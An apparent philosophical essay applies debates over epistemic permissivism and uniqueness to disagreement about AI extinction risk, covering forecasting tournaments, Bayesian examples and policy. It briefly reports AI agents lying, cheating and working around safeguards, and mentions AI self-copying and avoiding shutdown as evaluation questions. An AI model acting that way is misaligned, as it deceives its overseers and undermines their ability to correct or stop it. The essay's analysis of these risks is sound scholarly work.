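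Schoenfield is less confident about beliefs that people acquire as adults. A graduate student at Oxford might accept a philosophical distinction that she would have rejected at Harvard. She already had standards when she arrived, and her new belief may conflict with them without her noticing. If so, it may be irrational, and under Rational Independence she should worry. Childhood beliefs are less likely to conflict with a person's standards, because people build much of their later thinking around them.

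Schoenfield's view can sound inconsistent, since Sally should refuse a pill that changes her standards but needn't worry if she learns she took one long ago. It also conflicts with the principle that people should adopt any belief they know they will rationally hold once they are better informed. On that principle, a student admitted to Oxford should accept the distinction before hearing any argument for it. Schoenfield answers that people should defer to their future selves only if they will still have the same standards. For the same reason, an atheist needn't defer to a priest about miracles, even if the priest knows the Bible far better.

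### The Reasoning Room

Sally's reason for refusing the pills depends on her trust in her own standards. White could still say that an outsider who favors neither her standards nor the theist's would expect her reasoning to do no better than a pill. Titelbaum and Kopec reply in *Plausible Permissivism* that rational people with the same evidence can disagree and all be reliable, even from an outsider's point of view.

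Titelbaum and Kopec imagine ten people in a room who have the same evidence but reason about it differently. For each of a long series of hypotheses, nine people reach one conclusion and one reaches the opposite, and the majority is always right. Nobody can predict who will be the exception, and over time each person is the exception equally often. Each person is therefore right 90% of the time, whereas someone who took a randomly chosen belief-inducing pill would be right 50% of the time. Titelbaum and Kopec think that all ten may rationally believe their own conclusions, even though they know that one of them disagrees with the rest. They see a milder version of this in climate forecasting, where research groups apply different methods to roughly the same data.

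A second version of the example uses credences. Each person's reasoning leads to a credence of either 0.9 or 0.1 in a hypothesis H. Suppose that a woman at 0.9 picks one of the other nine people at random and finds that this person is at 0.1. If H is true, she is in the majority, and only one of the other nine disagrees with her. If H is false, she is the exception, and all nine disagree. Writing D for the discovery that the person disagrees, Bayes' theorem gives

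P(H given D) = (1/9 × 0.9) / (1/9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

She should drop from 0.9 to 0.5. If the other person had agreed, she could have been certain of H, since nobody agrees with the exception. This calculation gives an answer to Kelly's question of why two people should change their credences when they meet, if both already knew that the other's credence was reasonable. The woman already knew that someone disagreed, but meeting that person on her first try makes it more likely that she is the exception. Her original credence can have been rational even though she should now change it.

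Defenders of uniqueness can say that the ten people don't have the same evidence, because each also knows what their own reasoning concluded. Titelbaum and Kopec object that people could then create support for a claim by misjudging it. If the shared evidence favored not-H, a woman who wrongly took it to favor H would gain evidence for H by making that mistake. That sounds odd, but her conclusions are right nine times out of ten, so they are evidence, like readings from a fairly reliable thermometer. People whose thermometers disagree have different evidence, and the people in the room may too. The example is therefore a doubtful counterexample to uniqueness, but it shows that people can weigh the same data differently and all be much more reliable than a pill.

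How much better depends on how closely they agree. If the group splits nine to one on a yes-or-no question, up to 90% of them can be right. If they split six to four, at most 60% can be, and if they split evenly, exactly half are right, as White said. His charge therefore remains strong for questions that divide equally informed people evenly. The disagreement in the room would also end if all ten compared conclusions, because everyone would then learn the majority's answer.

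### Which cases are permissive, and how permissive

Even if some evidence is permissive, permissivists still have to explain which evidence is permissive and how wide a range of credences it allows, as Forrester demands in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*. They often say that the evidence is too thin or too messy to determine a single credence. Forrester replies that it must then somehow determine two, the ends of the permitted range.

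Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, so they don't have to explain why some of these priors are rational and others are not. On their view, almost any credence is allowed in almost every case. But then someone with your evidence could rationally be almost certain that the moon is made of cheese, which Forrester finds very implausible. He thinks that appealing to standards or goals raises the same problem. If Schoenfield allows people to give different weights to simplicity, she has to explain why one weight is rational and a slightly greater one is not.

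The natural reply is that the range of permitted credences has blurred edges, just as there is no exact height at which people become tall. Forrester argues that permission can't be vague like this. If one option is clearly permitted and another is borderline, people should choose the clear one, so he thinks the borderline option was never permitted. His argument is most persuasive if people can choose among several credences. On Schoenfield's view they can't, because their own standards and evidence already settle what they should think. Forrester's demand is fair, but it doesn't clearly favor uniqueness, whose defenders have similar trouble explaining why a single exact credence is the right one.

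In *The Case for Epistemic Options*, a draft book chapter from 2026, Elizabeth Jackson suggests looking for permissive cases where the evidence is complex and of several different kinds. In one example, a football team is deciding whether to draft a quarterback. His statistics are excellent, but on film he looks hesitant under pressure, and coaches and scouts disagree about his character. There is no obvious way to combine this evidence. Jackson thinks a member of the team's staff could rationally believe that he will succeed, believe that he won't, or withhold judgment. She expects the same of many long-range forecasts, which combine statistical models, expert testimony, background assumptions and stories about how events might unfold. The future of AI is one of her examples.

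Jackson contrasts cases of mixed evidence with a fair coin, where the evidence is perfectly balanced, the probability is 0.5, and people should withhold judgment. With mixed evidence, she thinks there is no precise probability, only a fairly wide interval that includes 0.5. If new evidence moves most of the interval above 0.5, disbelief may become irrational while belief and withholding both remain rational. Jackson is defending intrapersonal permissivism here, so her claim is stronger than Schoenfield's.

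Feldman would say that everyone should withhold judgment about the quarterback. Jackson replies briefly that this would lead to too much skepticism, because so much evidence is mixed, and leaves the full discussion to a later chapter. Her argument is mainly about belief, disbelief and withholding, not credences. A defender of uniqueness could accept her description of the evidence and treat the interval as an imprecise credence that everyone with that evidence should share. Jackson also doesn't say how wide the interval is in any particular case, so two forecasters at 0.3 and 0.6 couldn't use her account to find out whether both are rational.

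## What each view implies about the AI estimates

If two informed people put the probability of extinction from AI at 2% and 50%, defenders of uniqueness can attribute the gap to different evidence, a mistake in reasoning or estimates more precise than the evidence supports. Permissivists can also say that the two people may have different standards that are both reasonable. More than one explanation can apply to the same disagreement.

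| Explanation | Can both estimates be rational? | What the two people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | Yes, until they share it | Exchange evidence and estimates |
| A mistake in reasoning | No | Look for the mistake |
| Too much precision | No | Replace single numbers with ranges |
| Different standards (permissivists only) | Yes | Identify the standards and look for stronger evidence |

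### Different evidence

If only their evidence differs, talking should make the two people's estimates converge, even if they don't share everything they know. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians with identical priors can't knowingly disagree. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that this result requires their estimates and their rationality to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Each person can then treat the other's estimate as a sign of what the other has seen. If uniqueness applies to priors, all rational people have the same prior. So if two people openly stay at 2% and 50%, either at least one of them isn't fully rational or they aren't sure of each other's rationality.

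In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics. The concerned group were all experts in relevant fields, while most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. During the project, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The full study is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which the institute summarizes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

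The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. One was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By the participants' own forecasts, the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Other adversarial collaborations, in which opponents study their disagreement together, have also had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% of the scholars reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

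If missing evidence explained most of the gap, two months of discussion should have moved the groups further, even though it couldn't transfer everything that 22 people know. The forecasts' time span seems to have mattered more. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some skeptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. Over that period, the skeptics' median estimate for severe harm to humanity was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. This question also covered outcomes milder than extinction, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100.

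An analysis of podcast interviews also suggests that disagreement about AI risk doesn't come mainly from different facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. It then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find where each pair first diverged. Claims about current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of these points of divergence. Beliefs about causes made up 40% of the points of divergence, and forecasts 26%. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

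Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, so the method seems to represent the speakers fairly. But podcast guests mention only a small part of what they know, so two guests can agree on every fact they mention and still rely on different evidence they leave out. The method also can't show whether a disputed belief about causes is a mistake or a reasonable judgment, and Koçak and colleagues don't try to settle this.

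### Mistakes in reasoning

Some people may have misjudged the risk because they don't know the main arguments. Field investigated this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The respondents rated their familiarity with several technical ideas and their agreement with nine statements about AI. They then read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

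Respondents' beliefs fell into two groups. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. Those who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. 15% of the people familiar with scalable oversight (the problem of supervising systems more capable than humans) agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

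Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be right, but the correlation doesn't show it, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, just as people who believe in astrology know more astrological terms. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning, so a skeptic could say that they were the ones who lacked relevant knowledge. The random passages were a better test of whether reading changes minds, and they had little effect. But they were short, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

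In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives a first-hand account of how a thoughtful person can stop examining the arguments too early. He describes layers of argument. The first contains the objections that come to mind immediately, the second contains the usual replies, and so on. Until recently his own objections came from the first layer. One was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He had also put off reading about the subject, partly because he feared it would force him to face moral responsibilities. He now takes the risk more seriously but is too uncertain to recommend a position.

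Someone in Gowers's earlier position isn't an example of permissivism, because he didn't yet know the replies. But many of the experts who disagree do know them, and a critic who accuses one side of poor reasoning needs to point to a specific mistake or a bad record. Forecasting records help somewhat. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up to an earlier tournament found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to results on AI tests that later occurred. This is a reason to trust them less about how fast AI will improve, though someone can underestimate AI's future abilities and still be right about how dangerous it is.

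### Too much precision

Perhaps everyone who gives a single number is making the same mistake. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade prompted several such complaints in September and October 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the number makes the claim sound authoritative with no data behind it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no field has a record of predicting one.

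Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)* why such a record will be hard to build. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by asking for measurable predictions with deadlines and then checking who was right. Nobody could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI forecasters also estimate the chances of smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, which people can observe and learn from. These forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI.

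These criticisms fit the third explanation best, since they apply to an estimate of 2% as much as to one of 50%. They don't show that the evidence supports no estimate. Astronomers who saw a large asteroid heading for Earth could predict a catastrophe from physics, even if no asteroid had ever hit the planet. But with AI, people disagree about the mechanism, so they have no agreed theory from which to calculate.

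Someone with an imprecise credence might put extinction at 1% to 60%, and would update every probability in that range when new evidence arrived. On this view, the people at 2% and 50% are both too precise, but their estimates fall within the range, while 0.01% and 99% fall outside it. Averaging 2% and 50% to get 26% wouldn't help, because 26% is also a single precise number. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* notes the view that combining experts' beliefs in this way may overstate precision, and that sets of probabilities are a better model.

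This explanation lets defenders of uniqueness avoid choosing between 2% and 50%, but it commits them to exactly one rational range. They must then explain why that range ends at 60% and not 61%. Forrester asks permissivists to explain the same kind of cutoff.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes separating uncertainty that comes from chance from uncertainty that comes from ignorance. For example, a die might have a star on one side, blanks on two, and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence guarantees only one star, so the "belief" that a roll will show a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that answer doesn't show how much is unknown.

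Lohn shows that the two groups in the 2023 study could even have agreed on the amount of evidence for catastrophe. He divides a person's view into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against.

| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
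| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

Lohn offers these numbers only as a mathematical possibility, and he thinks the groups' actual arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe. But he is right that a single probability can't show whether the person giving it knows a lot or almost nothing. He recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side.

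### Different standards

The 2023 study contains some evidence for the explanation that only permissivists accept. Lohn reports that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the skeptics tended to doubt that such arguments were useful. The skeptics also thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. These are differences in what Schoenfield calls epistemic standards. They don't show that both sets of standards are reasonable, and a defender of uniqueness would say that one group trusts long arguments too much or too little.

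For Bayesians, standards are priors, and a made-up example shows how much these can matter. Ann's prior probability of catastrophe is 1% and Ben's is 50%. They then get the same evidence and agree that its likelihood ratio is 10. Multiplying their odds by 10 gives

Ann: 1/99 × 10 = 10/99, a credence of about 9%.

Ben: 1/1 × 10 = 10, a credence of about 91%.

Ben's odds are still 99 times Ann's after the evidence, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from 49 to 82 percentage points. Neither ignored the evidence or updated incorrectly, so if both priors were rational, both conclusions are too.

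Stronger evidence would bring Ann and Ben closer together. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, Ann would be at 99% and Ben at 99.99%. *Science and speculation* (Cotra 2026) describes science as a way of producing evidence strong enough to overwhelm differences in people's priors. This can take decades. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and scientists took about another eighty years to reach a consensus.

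More data won't necessarily bring agreement, however. Evidence changes a person's odds only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival. If the last few years of progress were about equally likely under a theory on which AI ends in catastrophe and one on which it ends well, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and people's priors barely change. People may also disagree about what a result means. When an AI system finds serious security flaws in software, one person may see a dangerous capability and another a tool for fixing the flaws. This objection supports the view that different standards explain the spread, because it implies that even perfect reasoners could still have very different estimates.

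Cotra is more hopeful. She points out that people once debated whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and all three have since happened. Researchers have also seen thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. She thinks a consensus strong enough to support technical standards could still form in time. Participants in the 2023 study expected the answers to their best short-term questions to change their views only slightly, which gives some reason for doubt. But to support a technical standard, people need to agree only on particular dangers, not on p(doom).

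Small differences can also build up over a long argument. In another invented example, a catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn, and a person estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Someone who gives every step 0.5 and someone who gives every step 0.9 reach

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6% and 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%.

Even if two people differ only moderately, one assigning 0.6 to each of the six steps and the other 0.8, their final estimates are about 5% and 26%. A permissivist who allows moderate leeway at each step must therefore allow a wide spread at the end, or explain why some combinations of reasonable judgments are unreasonable. The widest gaps appear only when each person leans the same way at every step. Someone who assigns 0.5 to three steps and 0.9 to the other three ends up at about 9%.

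Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, get an even wider spread by considering four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban prevents this, powerful systems have goals that spare humanity, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 10% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. They consider the last figure unreasonably optimistic and think the risk is at least 5%.

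In a reply, Leonard Dung objects that the list may be incomplete. For example, many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check even if humans controlled none of them. Leaving out a way to survive makes doom look too likely. Adding a category for "everything else" doesn't solve this, since people can't estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't considered. The six-step example makes doom look too unlikely, because it describes only one route to catastrophe. Dung suggests using lists of ways to survive for an upper bound and lists of routes to catastrophe for a lower one. This is sensible, but the bounds are only as reliable as the estimates for each step, so people with different standards will also get different bounds.

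### Acting on estimates that differ

Permissivism causes little trouble for private decisions, because people with different rational estimates can each act on their own estimate. Immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone. If his estimate and a colleague's much lower one are both rational, the colleague could reasonably carry on with mathematics.

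A government has to choose one policy for people who put the risk at 2% and people who put it at 50%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor appeal to the principle that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If permissivism is true, someone at 2% could reasonably reject restrictions based on a 50% estimate, which seems to strengthen their case, but someone at 50% could just as reasonably reject a decision to let companies go ahead based on a 2% estimate. The principle supports inaction only if restricting people is worse than exposing them to a danger.

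Cotra disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk but has some sympathy with their position. She fears that if governments relied less on established science, vaccine bans would be a more likely result than careful AI regulation. But she also thinks that such high standards of evidence could be fatal in the case of AI. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues that people should need much less evidence to take a possible harm seriously when it is catastrophic. Taking a danger seriously can mean just funding research into it, which is much easier to justify than a ban.

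The cost of a measure therefore matters as much as the probability. A precaution that would certainly prevent a catastrophe, at 1% of the catastrophe's cost, is worth taking for anyone whose credence is above 1%, so the people at 2% and 50% can both support it. If it costs 10% as much as the catastrophe, only the person at 50% should. Governments can look for measures of the first kind without deciding whose estimate is right. For more expensive measures, they have to decide how much weight to give each side, and those weights don't follow from either uniqueness or permissivism.

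When several companies can each act alone, the most optimistic one may decide for everybody. If four of five developers consider a system too dangerous to release and the fifth doesn't, the fifth can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* examines this problem, which would disappear if everyone made the same estimate. If permissivism is true, all five developers may be rational, so better reasoning won't necessarily remove the danger. The paper proposes that each developer become less willing to act alone, even if this means holding back a system it rationally believes is safe.
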